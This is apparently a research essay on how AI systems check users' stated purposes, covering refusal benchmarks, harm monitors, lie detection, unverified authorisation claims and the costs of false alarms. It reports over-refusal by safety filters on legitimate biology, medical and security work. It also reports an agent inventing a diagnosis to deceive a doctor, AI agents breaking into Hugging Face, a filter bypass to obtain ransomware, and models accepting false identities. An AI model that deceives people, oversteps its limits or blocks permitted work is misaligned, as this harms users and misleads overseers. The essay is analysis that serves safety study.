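Meguimtsop and Acuna made smaller changes that left the requests improper. Adding the user's personal stake to 39 requests raised the refusal rate from 55% to 63%. In another 13, they replaced a stated goal of misleading people with one of improving the document, and the refusal rate fell from 44% to 41%. With so few requests, that fall could easily be due to chance. But across the whole benchmark, models refused requests with the more respectable goal about 7 percentage points less often, after adjusting for other differences.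 This suggests that a harmless-sounding goal can make a model more likely to overlook an improper action, though the effect looks modest.

### Recognising a problem without acting on it

A model that recognises a problem when asked about a request may still help when given the same request as a task. In the misconduct study, the models refused only 33% of the least explicit improper requests, and complied with 66% of those they had separately identified as misconduct. Of all the improper requests each model had recognised, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% and the much older GPT-4o with 72.5%.

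The gap also appears in AI agents that operate a phone by reading its screen, tapping and typing. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew up 144 misuse tasks from officially reported violations of laws and regulations, including fraud, harassment and fake reviews. They asked six models whether each of these tasks, and each of 144 harmless tasks, was harmful. They also told the models to carry out 1,381 misuse tasks based on the same violations.

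| Model | Misuse tasks it called harmful when asked | Misuse tasks it refused at the first step | Harmless tasks it called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 37.9% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1% | 2.2% | 99.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6% | 7.5% | 84.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 0% | 100% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.6% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 0% | 100% |

The refusal figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because an agent may start a task and refuse later. On 50 tasks with a real phone, GPT-5.4 refused 76% and Seed-2.0-Pro 20%, while GUI-Owl and AutoGLM still refused none. Some tasks, such as posting displays of wealth to provoke envy, count as misuse only under the regulations that the researchers chose, so a model that carried one out was not necessarily failing by its developer's standards.

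The perfect scores on harmless tasks are less impressive than they look. A model that makes no mistakes on 144 harmless tasks could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which is twice the rate of the original check on the invented service.

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap inside two of the open models. They identified internal units that respond more strongly to harmful questions than to harmless ones, and found that these units were much less active when the same misuse task was given as an instruction to act. Increasing these units' activity raised refusals from none to roughly 60%, with a small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The models therefore seem to contain some relevant information that they fail to use when acting. One possible reason is that their later training to operate phones weakened the effect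 of their safety training.

A simpler remedy is to make the model judge a request before answering it. When Meguimtsop and Acuna added an instruction to do this, the models refused 87% of improper requests, up from 58%, and 6% of legitimate ones, up from 2%. The instruction also made a refusal weaker evidence of misconduct, because the models had been about 29 times as likely to refuse an improper request as a legitimate one and were now about 15 times as likely. A provider that adds this instruction should therefore be more cautious about counting refusals towards a suspension.

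The instruction also worked much better for some models than others. On the least explicit improper requests, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 5.6% to 31%. A provider would have to test the instruction on its own model.

Another option is a separate detector that reads only the user's request. In the phone study, two such detectors missed at most 3.5% of misuse tasks but flagged 9% and 11% of harmless ones. The users had not stated a purpose, so the detectors judged only whether each task was harmful in itself. A detector that also received the user's stated purpose would come closer to checking for a mismatch, but nobody seems to have measured how much this would help.

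An AI agent can also give a false purpose itself. In one phone test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented a diagnosis so that an online doctor would prescribe a restricted product. The user had asked for the product but had not told the agent to lie. The doctor's questions were in effect a check on the purpose of the order, and the agent answered them with a false purpose that matched it.

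### Judging an unexplained request

Judging an odd-looking request requires knowledge of what people with the stated purpose normally need. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because defenders study the same techniques as attackers. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which students defend computer systems against professional testers. All the prompts were legitimate, since the event was sanctioned and the students were trying to protect the systems.

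Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive answers and answers too general to use as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. People defending a network have good reason to use such words, so the models were often reacting to vocabulary that the students' purpose explained.

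Stating the purpose seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said that they were authorised or defending a system, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove these statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Among prompts with attack-related words, the models refused 50.0% of those with a statement of authorisation and 28.7% of those without one.

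These figures leave some doubt about how much the statements themselves affected refusals. The overall refusal rate implies that only about 6% of the prompts stated authorisation, and students may have been more likely to mention it when asking for something sensitive. Removing the statement from the same prompts avoids that problem, but the researchers appear to have rewritten only prompts that a model had refused. If so, part of the fall in refusals could be chance, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the second time.

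The study also included no attackers, so it cannot show whether the models' distrust of claims of authorisation is justified. If attackers make such claims three times as often as defenders do, a claim is evidence of misuse, even if most people who make it are honest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learnt to distrust these claims because attackers use them.

No one seems to have repeated this experiment on models from 2026, but fairly recent models still seem to judge security work superficially. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested eight models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, on web security tasks. Many judged a target by its appearance without investigating it. As a result, some refused to test harmless practice systems, and most seldom refused tasks on realistic copies of sensitive websites.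 Models rarely refused because of something they found by examining the target. Their main weakness here was that they did not gather evidence, and better reasoning about the user's words would not fix that.

### Requests that look worse in sequence

Some requests look suspicious only in light of earlier ones, as the landlord's question about the child's school did. Pramod and colleagues built the Oxford benchmark to test whether monitors can detect harm that emerges this way. They ran 17 monitor set-ups on artificial records of agents at work and measured how well each separated harmful records from harmless ones. The usual measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful record a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1.

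They also measured how many harmful records each monitor flagged when it could flag at most 10% of harmless ones, and how often its first flag was on time. A flag was on time if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the overall goal. The results below are for four monitors that used the Gemma 4 model, on tasks in which harm emerged over many steps.

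| What the monitor did | AUC | Harmful records flagged | First flag on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind it | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Read the whole conversation and judged the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Picked out relevant passages, then scored them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

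The monitor that flagged the most harmful records had the worst timing. Most of its early flags fell on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. When the researchers also accepted flags up to four messages early, the share counted as on time rose by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five set-ups they checked. A flag that early may be fine for stopping an agent before it does harm, but it may come before there is enough evidence to decide whether to suspend a user.

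The timing figures probably also overstate the share of flags raised on time, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each monitor using the same records on which they tested it. When they set thresholds on separate records, that share fell by about 12 percentage points on average for the Gemma monitors.

A 10% limit on false positives is reasonable for comparing monitors, but it would allow about 100,000 false alarms across the invented service's million sessions.

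The benchmark also includes records in which the agent refused at its first opportunity to do something harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these records. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. The flags might be correct, however, if the monitor is meant to assess the user's purpose, since the user still asked for something harmful.

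Real conversations may be harder to judge, because one model wrote all the agents' actions and simulated the results of their commands. Models also marked where harm began in the multi-step records. When a different model re-marked 40 of these records, it chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The main results do not cover users who study the monitor and adapt to it. The monitors also did not have to compare the requests with a purpose the user had declared, so the results measure how well they recognise developing harm, which is only part of recognising a mismatch.

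### Detecting a false purpose that fits

Work cited by Jones and colleagues indicates that real offenders have given AI models false but legitimate-sounding purposes, sometimes successfully. If such a purpose explains every request, a system that compares the purpose with the requests will find no mismatch, however capable it is. It would have to detect the lie in the person's words or find evidence elsewhere.

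People are poor at detecting lies from words and behaviour alone, and they tend to believe what they hear. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of earlier experiments put their average accuracy at about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) reports 54.6% for language models judging whether statements were true. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that structured interviews and scoring methods can raise human accuracy to around 70%. These methods need a trained person to question the speaker or score a transcript, which would be slow and expensive for millions of users.

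Classifiers trained specifically to detect lies do better than unaided people. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results for 3,653 of them and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4% when half the statements were lies. A classifier with that accuracy has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 if it is equally accurate on truths and lies. On the invented service, where 1 session in 10,000 is misuse, a verdict that the user was lying would raise the chance of misuse only to about 1 in 3,400.

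Even that figure may not apply to statements of purpose. About 42% of the studies that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used tasks based on fake reviews, and another 16% used accounts of past experiences. A statement of purpose is about the future, and a person can describe a real job accurately while hiding one bad intention. Only about 12% of the studies used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check. Accuracy was also about 5 percentage points lower when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset from the one they had trained it on, and a provider would likewise have to apply its classifier to new users.

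Classifiers also made poor use of the fact that one kind of statement was more common. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a program would get by always guessing that kind. Lies may make up far less than 10% of the purposes that an AI provider's users state.

More advanced models have not solved the problem. Loconte and colleagues found that large language models did no better than simpler methods. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) also found that larger models were not notably more accurate, and suggests that models may rely on whether a statement is factually plausible. This would be a serious weakness in a purpose check, because a competent liar chooses a plausible purpose. The larger models in that study were GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3, so newer ones might do better. But a short, plausible statement may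 not contain enough evidence of a lie.

### Claims of authorisation and identity

A false claim of authorisation can make a harmful request look acceptable. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked nine open models to act as safety monitors and approve or refuse requests from two existing collections. Adding an unsupported claim that an action was authorised raised the approval rate for harmful requests from 15.6% to 29.8% in one collection, and for unsafe agent actions from 53.0% to 73.5% in the other.

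Campbell and colleagues found the opposite, but the two results are compatible because the studies tested different models on different tasks. Campbell's models answered students with legitimate requests, while Hu's decided whether to approve harmful ones. Most of Hu's models had only 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently. In both studies, though, models changed their decisions because of a claim they could not check, with some giving it too much credit and others treating it as a warning sign.

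Hu also tested what happens when a system loses the information that a claim is unverified. In 40 borderline cases, the monitors were given a note that an action was authorised, with or without a label marking the claim as unverified. The Qwen2.5-14B model approved 9% of the actions with the label and 98% without it, the same rate as when the note described the claim as verified. A larger hosted model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, approved 6% with the label and almost 99% without it.

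An AI system can lose such a label even without an attacker. When five models shortened notes for later use, between 36% and 90% of the notes no longer conveyed that the claim was unverified. Telling monitors to reject unverified authorisation did not reliably solve the problem, because some monitors still approved too much and others refused legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status as separate data attached to the claim. In a purpose check, a system summarising a long conversation should therefore never turn "says he is returning a deposit" into "is returning a deposit".

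Models may also mistake knowledge for proof of identity. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) falsely told five models that the user had helped develop them. All five rejected the unsupported claim. The researchers then asked each model to devise its own test of the claim. Claude declined, and ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that the answers could show only what the user knew. Qwen, Mistral and Llama set questions, judged the answers and accepted the false identity without any outside evidence.

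The false identity did not unlock restricted information in these tests. Llama still refused requests for secrets. Qwen and Mistral replied that the user's new status gave no extra access, but the evidence for those two models is mainly their own descriptions of what they would do. Abbas and Xu report one scripted sequence per model, so the experiment shows that this mistake can happen but not how often.

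The same mistake could affect a purpose check that relies on follow-up questions. Answering detailed questions about vaccine research shows that a person knows about vaccines, but not that they work at a children's hospital or that the hospital approved the project.

Making models more suspicious would not solve this problem either, because they can also reject true claims. In a simulated system administration task, Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed 60–70% of genuine security alerts as attempts to deceive it, according to *SysAdmin* (2026). The alerts contained the correct code, but the model reasoned that an attacker could have stolen it. A code sent through the same channel as the user's messages is weak verification. Providers would do better to confirm claims through a separate system and pass the results to the model in a form users cannot imitate.

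### What a direct test would need

A direct test could pair each request with several purposes. For example, the same request for a chemical supplier's address might come from a school technician, a translator and someone who gives no purpose. Before testing, experts in each trade would label each request as explained, unexplained or contradicted by its stated purpose. Researchers could then report how often a system noticed contradictions and how often it misjudged unexplained requests. The honest cases should include people with unusual methods, because a system that had learnt only the most common way to do a job would otherwise score too well.

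Testing whether AI systems can detect a false purpose that fits the requested actions would require a separate experiment with people who have a reason to lie. Some participants could receive a harmless but restricted goal and a payment if they persuaded the system to help, while others did real work with the same tools. Human reviewers should judge the same conversations. Giving half the reviewers and half the systems outside evidence, such as confirmation from an employer, would show how much verification improves on reading the user's words alone.

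The test would also need far more legitimate cases than these studies used. On the invented service, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half the flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a system met that standard, researchers would need about 37,500 legitimate sessions with no false alarms. The student competition had 2,390 legitimate prompts, and the misconduct benchmark had 270.

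## What false alarms cost legitimate users and how the cost can be reduced

The threshold for acting on a flag depends on $c$, the cost of acting against a legitimate user. In the calculations for the invented service, a ban cost such a user $500. In practice, the harm from a false alarm can range from a few seconds' delay to a missed medical treatment.

Suppose a baby has tyrosinaemia type 1, a rare inherited disease that can destroy the liver. It is treated with nitisinone, which came out of research on weedkillers. The baby's father tells an AI assistant that he is looking after his son and asks how much nitisinone would be dangerous for a 7-kilogram child. A system that has information about the disease would treat this as a parent checking a dose, but one that has information only about the weedkiller might treat it as a question about poisoning a baby, which contradicts the father's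 stated purpose.

| Kind of cost | What happens to the father | Can the provider put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | He rewords the question or looks elsewhere | No, but the loss is usually small |
| Denied service | He gets no answer, or loses his account and the records in it | It can restore the account, but the answer may come too late |
| Disclosure | He explains his son's diagnosis or sends a copy of his passport | It can delete its copies, unless someone has already stolen them |
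| Suspicion on record | A log shows that he asked how to poison a baby | Yes, if he learns of the entry and can challenge it |
| Silence | He stops asking about his son's medicine | Rarely, because it doesn't know what he would have asked |

A check's false-positive rate can fall without any improvement in the check if legitimate users stop asking. On the invented service, users with unusual needs accounted for 2% of legitimate sessions but about 4,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. If half of these users gave up, false alarms would drop to about 8,000, and the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.8%.

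### People whom AI safeguards stopped in 2026

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns content filters, which classify requests without checking their purpose. A false alarm harms the user just as much whether or not the system checked the purpose, and some of these cases show what can go wrong when a system cannot reliably take purpose into account.

In July AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. They first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines.

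If so, the block was a mistake by Anthropic's standards. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the benign tasks that Fable 5's cybersecurity filter is not meant to stop, and says any blocks on them are likely false positives.

Hugging Face says that AI analysis took hours where the work would usually take days, but it does not say how long the blocked requests delayed it. Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group in *The safety penalty*, says that switching to an open model delayed the response, and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly because running open models is not their business. The switch also kept the stolen credentials in the log within Hugging Face's own systems. The company added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

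In November, a software developer described a smaller case in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting several days, sending identity papers and letting Anthropic keep his data, and he doubted he would be approved. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, another open model.

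This is a single, angry account that gives only one side. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that the developer does not say which Claude model he used, though the post drew over 500 points on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. Cornelißen advises users to say specifically that the project is theirs and the work is defensive. That may not help with every model, since the student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study got more refusals when they mentioned authorisation.

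Two other accounts come from specialists. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a security tester who asked Claude Code in April about the settings of git, a common tool for managing code, and got a message about "violative cyber content". Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5's filter switched him to a weaker model at the start of nearly every session, even when he typed only "Hello" (The Register, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). A greeting contains nothing dangerous, so either something else in the session set off the filter or the filter was faulty.

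A small test from June shows how uneven such blocks can be. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a tester put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked out of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School mathematics | 0 |
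| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The overall block rate was 36%, but that average doesn't reflect what either a biology student or a philosopher would experience. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions, and the blocked requests returned an error that mentioned the usage policy, so the filter was almost certainly responsible. Fifteen questions per subject is too few to give an exact rate, but even if the filter blocked only 80% of school biology questions, the chance of it blocking all 15 would be less than 4%.

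These figures are out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that a rewritten filter had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting laboratory results.

The specialists and the developer all had established jobs. People without one probably have more trouble, but the evidence about them is much thinner.

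| Group | Why a check might stop them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | Their work looks like an attack | Documented in several cases and in tests |
| Biology, chemistry and medical students | Their coursework shares words with dangerous research | Documented in small tests |
| Disease researchers | They ask about pathogens every day | One account |
| Developers at small firms | They cannot wait for approval, or won't hand over their data | One account, and that developer does not give the size of his firm |
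| Independent and early-career researchers | They have no employer, clients or publications to confirm their work | Likely, because the verification programmes reserve most access for organisations |
| Journalists and novelists | They ask about crimes they don't intend to commit | Likely |
| People with rare illnesses | Few reviewers know what their treatment involves | Likely |
| Newcomers to a trade | They don't know the terms that an expert would use | Likely |

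The people in the last four rows are also less likely to leave evidence of a false alarm. A company with a security team can publish a report when a filter blocks it, but the father of a sick baby will probably just close the window.

### What providers publish about their errors

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a false-positive rate for these safeguards. Anthropic mostly publishes changes in how often they block requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Without the starting rate, a user cannot tell whether blocks fell from 10% of requests to 4.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.045%.

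Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated that something like 5% of a user's ordinary queries were blocked when Fable 5 launched (thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks on developers' traffic to affect only "a small portion" of it. If misuse is rare, nearly all blocks fall on legitimate users, so the share of traffic blocked is very close to the false-positive rate.

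Anthropic would not count all of those blocks as false positives, because it uses the term for "uses the classifier is not intended to block". A virologist developing a vaccine is a legitimate user, but Fable 5's filter is meant to block virology research, so blocking the virologist's work would count as correct. A provider could therefore report a very low error rate even if its filter blocked every virologist.

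Account bans are easier to count. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. It received about 398,000 appeals and overturned about 42,000 bans, equal to 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans.

The true share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4%, because most people who lose an account may never appeal. If 11% of all bans were mistaken, 1.2 million accounts would be affected. That estimate is probably far too high, since people with good grounds are more likely to appeal, and someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to. Neither figure is limited to bans caused by misjudging a user's purpose.

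### Closed bank accounts and refused pain medicine

Banks have long closed accounts over suspected risks, and officials in two countries have investigated the practice. In 2023, amid complaints that British banks were dropping customers for their political views, the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked 34 firms how many accounts they had closed, suspended or refused, and why. The FCA found four cases and four complaints in which firms had recorded a customer's opinions as the reason. It followed these up and did not find that political beliefs had caused any closure, according to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority's debanking report*.

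In a 2024 update, the FCA confirmed that inactivity and concerns about financial crime were by far the most common reasons for account closures. Its reviews collected firms' reasons but did not establish how many of the customers suspected of crime were innocent, so they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. Consumer groups and others told the FCA that some firms' crime controls caused difficulties, and that customers in vulnerable circumstances might be faring worse. A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Reports on Payment Account Access and Closures* notes that the data on access were limited or unclear.

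The House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in February 2024 that large banks had closed over 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of those they held. Many of these closures had ordinary causes, such as a firm that had stopped trading, so the figure is only an upper limit on wrongful closures.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, reviewed nine of the largest. It found that between 2020 and 2023 they had restricted some lawful industries, for instance by requiring extra reviews and approvals before serving them (OCC, 2025). A gun shop or a coal company faced the extra review whatever its own record, so the restrictions were more like a filter that blocks nearly all biology than a check on one customer. The OCC was also going through nearly 100,000 consumer complaints. Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial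 Findings From Debanking Review* describes this as a search for possible cases, so the number does not show how many customers the banks treated wrongly.

In pain medicine, a false alarm can leave a patient without treatment. US states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and software called NarxCare uses them to give patients a risk score, based partly on how many doctors and pharmacies they have used. In 2021 the magazine *WIRED* reported on Kathryn, a woman in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease of the womb lining. A hospital stopped her opioid painkillers and sent her home in pain, and her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. She came to suspect that the cause was her two sick dogs' medicine, which the database listed under her name.

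Few figures isolate the effect of such scores. Lagisetty and colleagues (2019) phoned 194 clinics in Michigan about a new patient who already took opioids for chronic pain, and 79 of them (41%) said they would not prescribe the drugs. No score was involved, so this measures reluctance to treat a whole group. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied about 114,000 US patients on stable, high doses of opioids and found 9.3 overdose or withdrawal emergencies per 100 patients a year after doctors reduced the dose, compared with 5.5 otherwise. Doctors may have cut the dose for patients already in more danger, which would explain part of the difference.

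A refusal by an AI system is usually less harmful than either of these. The father can phone the hospital, but Kathryn could not buy the drug elsewhere, and a shop without a bank account can hardly pay its suppliers. The difference in harm is smaller when AI is part of urgent work, as it was at Hugging Face, or when someone has no specialist to phone.

### Severe harm and determined offenders

Anthropic knew that its first biology filter would frustrate many legitimate users. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also believed the model could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else. If one request in a billion could lead to an epidemic, interrupting a great many students may be justified.

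Mowshowitz adds that critics compare the filter with the wrong alternative. Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without safeguards, so a user who is sent back to an older model 5% of the time would otherwise have had only the older model. The argument is good for users who get the stronger model for the rest of their work. It is weaker for a virologist, whose work the filter nearly always blocks, and it doesn't show that 5% was the lowest rate Anthropic could have reached.

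Blocking legitimate work can also cause severe harm. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom. If a filter had delayed that research, it would have harmed patients who had never heard of the filter. These losses are harder to see than an attack, so a provider may leave them out of $c$.

The usual reply is that safeguards mainly stop honest people, because determined offenders use something else. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July with labels indicating that their safety filters had been removed. Bianco writes that after providers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models on their own machines, and that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The model that broke into Hugging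 Face was one that OpenAI was testing with its safeguards deliberately removed.

The number of models is weak evidence, since it shows neither how capable they are nor who uses them. But the argument does change the calculation. Let $d$ be the share of the harm that blocked misusers go on to cause with other tools. Blocking then prevents only $(1-d)L$, and is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{c}{c+(1-d)L}$$

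If $d$ is 90%, blocking prevents only $1,000 of the $10,000 of harm per misuser, and the threshold rises from the original 4.8% to 33%. If $L$ is $10 billion, blocking prevents $1 billion of harm even when $d$ is 90%, and the threshold is about 1 in 2 million. Displacement is therefore a strong argument against strict checks on ordinary misuse but a weak one against checks on catastrophic misuse, unless offenders can replace almost all of the help they lose.

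Anthropic already applies some of this reasoning in cybersecurity. It aims to let Fable 5 find only those flaws that other widely available models can also find. Under this approach, a block should not be permanent, because $d$ rises as open models improve, and a restriction that was once justified may later hinder only defenders.

A refusal also never drives every offender to another tool. Someone acting on impulse may not know how to run an open model, and a stalker may give up if the first tool refuses. A safeguard probably stops the less skilled offenders, who can still do a lot of harm to one person.

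### Ways to reduce the cost

A neutral question is the least burdensome remedy. The assistant could ask the father, "Are you checking a prescribed dose?" This doesn't accuse him of anything, and it asks only for the fact the answer depends on, not a full account of his son's illness. But it also suggests an acceptable answer to someone who wants to poison a child. A more open question, such as "What is this for?", hints less at an acceptable answer but asks the father to disclose more. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than the model before it, for instance by asking. This doesn't show how many honest users answer, take offence or leave.

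An assistant can also help with the part of a request that the stated purpose explains. Without naming a dangerous amount, it could tell the father that a specialist sets the dose by weight and adjusts it after blood tests. It could also tell him to phone a poison helpline at once if the baby has had too much. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar approach by having 480 people rate different responses to requests with an assigned motive. General information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

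That result concerns how people felt, not whether they got what they needed. The partial answers in the study were also deliberately vague, with no notice that anything was missing. A parent might think such an answer was complete, which would be dangerous if the question was about a medicine. The assistant should say what it has left out, though Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether people would still prefer the partial answer if it did.

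Restricting the action instead of the account reduces the harm from a false alarm. When Fable's filter blocks a request about biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic now has an older model answer it, so the user gets a lower-quality answer but can continue the conversation. In the June test, blocked questions returned an error, which could halt a larger job shared by several AI agents. An older model may also be weakest on rare diseases, so the father could lose more from the switch than someone asking about hay fever. But a misuser also keeps the account and can try again, so the provider still has to watch for repeated attempts.

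Verifying people once can replace many later interruptions. Helton applied to Anthropic's verification programme and got approval within a few days. The approval did not permit ransomware, but Helton then got Claude Code to write some. One tester's experience in April does not show how well the programme works now, but relaxing a filter for honest members also relaxes it for anyone wrongly admitted.

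Verification also brings continuing burdens. According to Cornelißen, members of Anthropic's programme must replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days, and from December 15 they will need logins that resist phishing. Cornelißen also warns that agreeing to let Anthropic keep the data is a risk, because security work often describes the weaknesses of a firm's own product. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a security key. Such requirements may put off a student, though they are minor for a bank.

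Hugging Face's case shows that providers have to verify organisations before an emergency, because a decision that takes two days would come too late in a weekend attack. A provider could let organisations it has already verified override a block for a few hours and then review what they did, as hospitals do when a doctor needs a restricted record. Offering this to unknown users would be reckless, and hospitals' experience suggests that someone would have to check the overrides promptly and keep them rare.

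A reviewer who knows the field could clear the father in a minute, but paying experts to review all of the invented service's roughly 10,000 flags would cost about $100,000, at ten minutes per flag and $60 an hour. That is less than the $800,000 of harm in the 80 true cases, but no single reviewer would know metabolic disease, network security and fireworks. Reviewers would also have to read private conversations, and a scientist's reviewer might be a competitor.

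Experts can help more people by correcting the rules than by reviewing cases. One corrected rule about nitisinone, for example, would help every family with the disease, and none of them would have to explain themselves. Before the August update, Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rules that its biology filter learns from, then retrained it on the revised rules. The 85% fall in switches to a weaker model came after this retraining. It is the best evidence for any of these remedies, but it comes from Anthropic's own tests and doesn't separate the experts' contribution from the rest of the retraining.

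People can challenge a decision only if they know about it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it limited the model's help with developing advanced language models and did not tell the affected users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that after complaints the company apologised and made the restriction visible. While the restriction was hidden, a researcher who got poor answers because of it might have blamed the model or their own idea, and would not have known there was a decision to appeal.

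Giving reasons can also teach misusers how to avoid detection, but a provider can limit this by naming the subject of the concern and not the words that set off the filter. Banks have a harder problem, since the law often forbids them to tell a customer about a suspicion. Advance notice can partly substitute for an explanation. Mortgage Solutions (2023) reported that the UK had raised the minimum notice for closing an account from 60 to 90 days, which gives customers more time to find another bank. An AI provider could similarly let most suspended users download their files. Appeals help less with urgent needs, because a successful appeal next week would not help a father who needs to know tonight whether he has given his son too much medicine.

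Finally, providers could publish error rates for different groups of users, since a single average would hide differences like those in the June test. Bianco advises security teams to record how often models refuse them, and providers could combine these records by field. Providers might struggle to collect enough sessions from small groups, such as people with rare diseases, to calculate a reliable rate.

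To publish false-alarm rates by group, a provider would have to know which users belong to each group, and patients may not want to be identified as such. Providers can avoid classifying their users by testing the filter on questions that patients, novelists or junior researchers have written and agreed to share. The published rates would also show misusers which subjects the filter flags least often, so a provider might give exact figures to outside auditors and rounded ones to the public.
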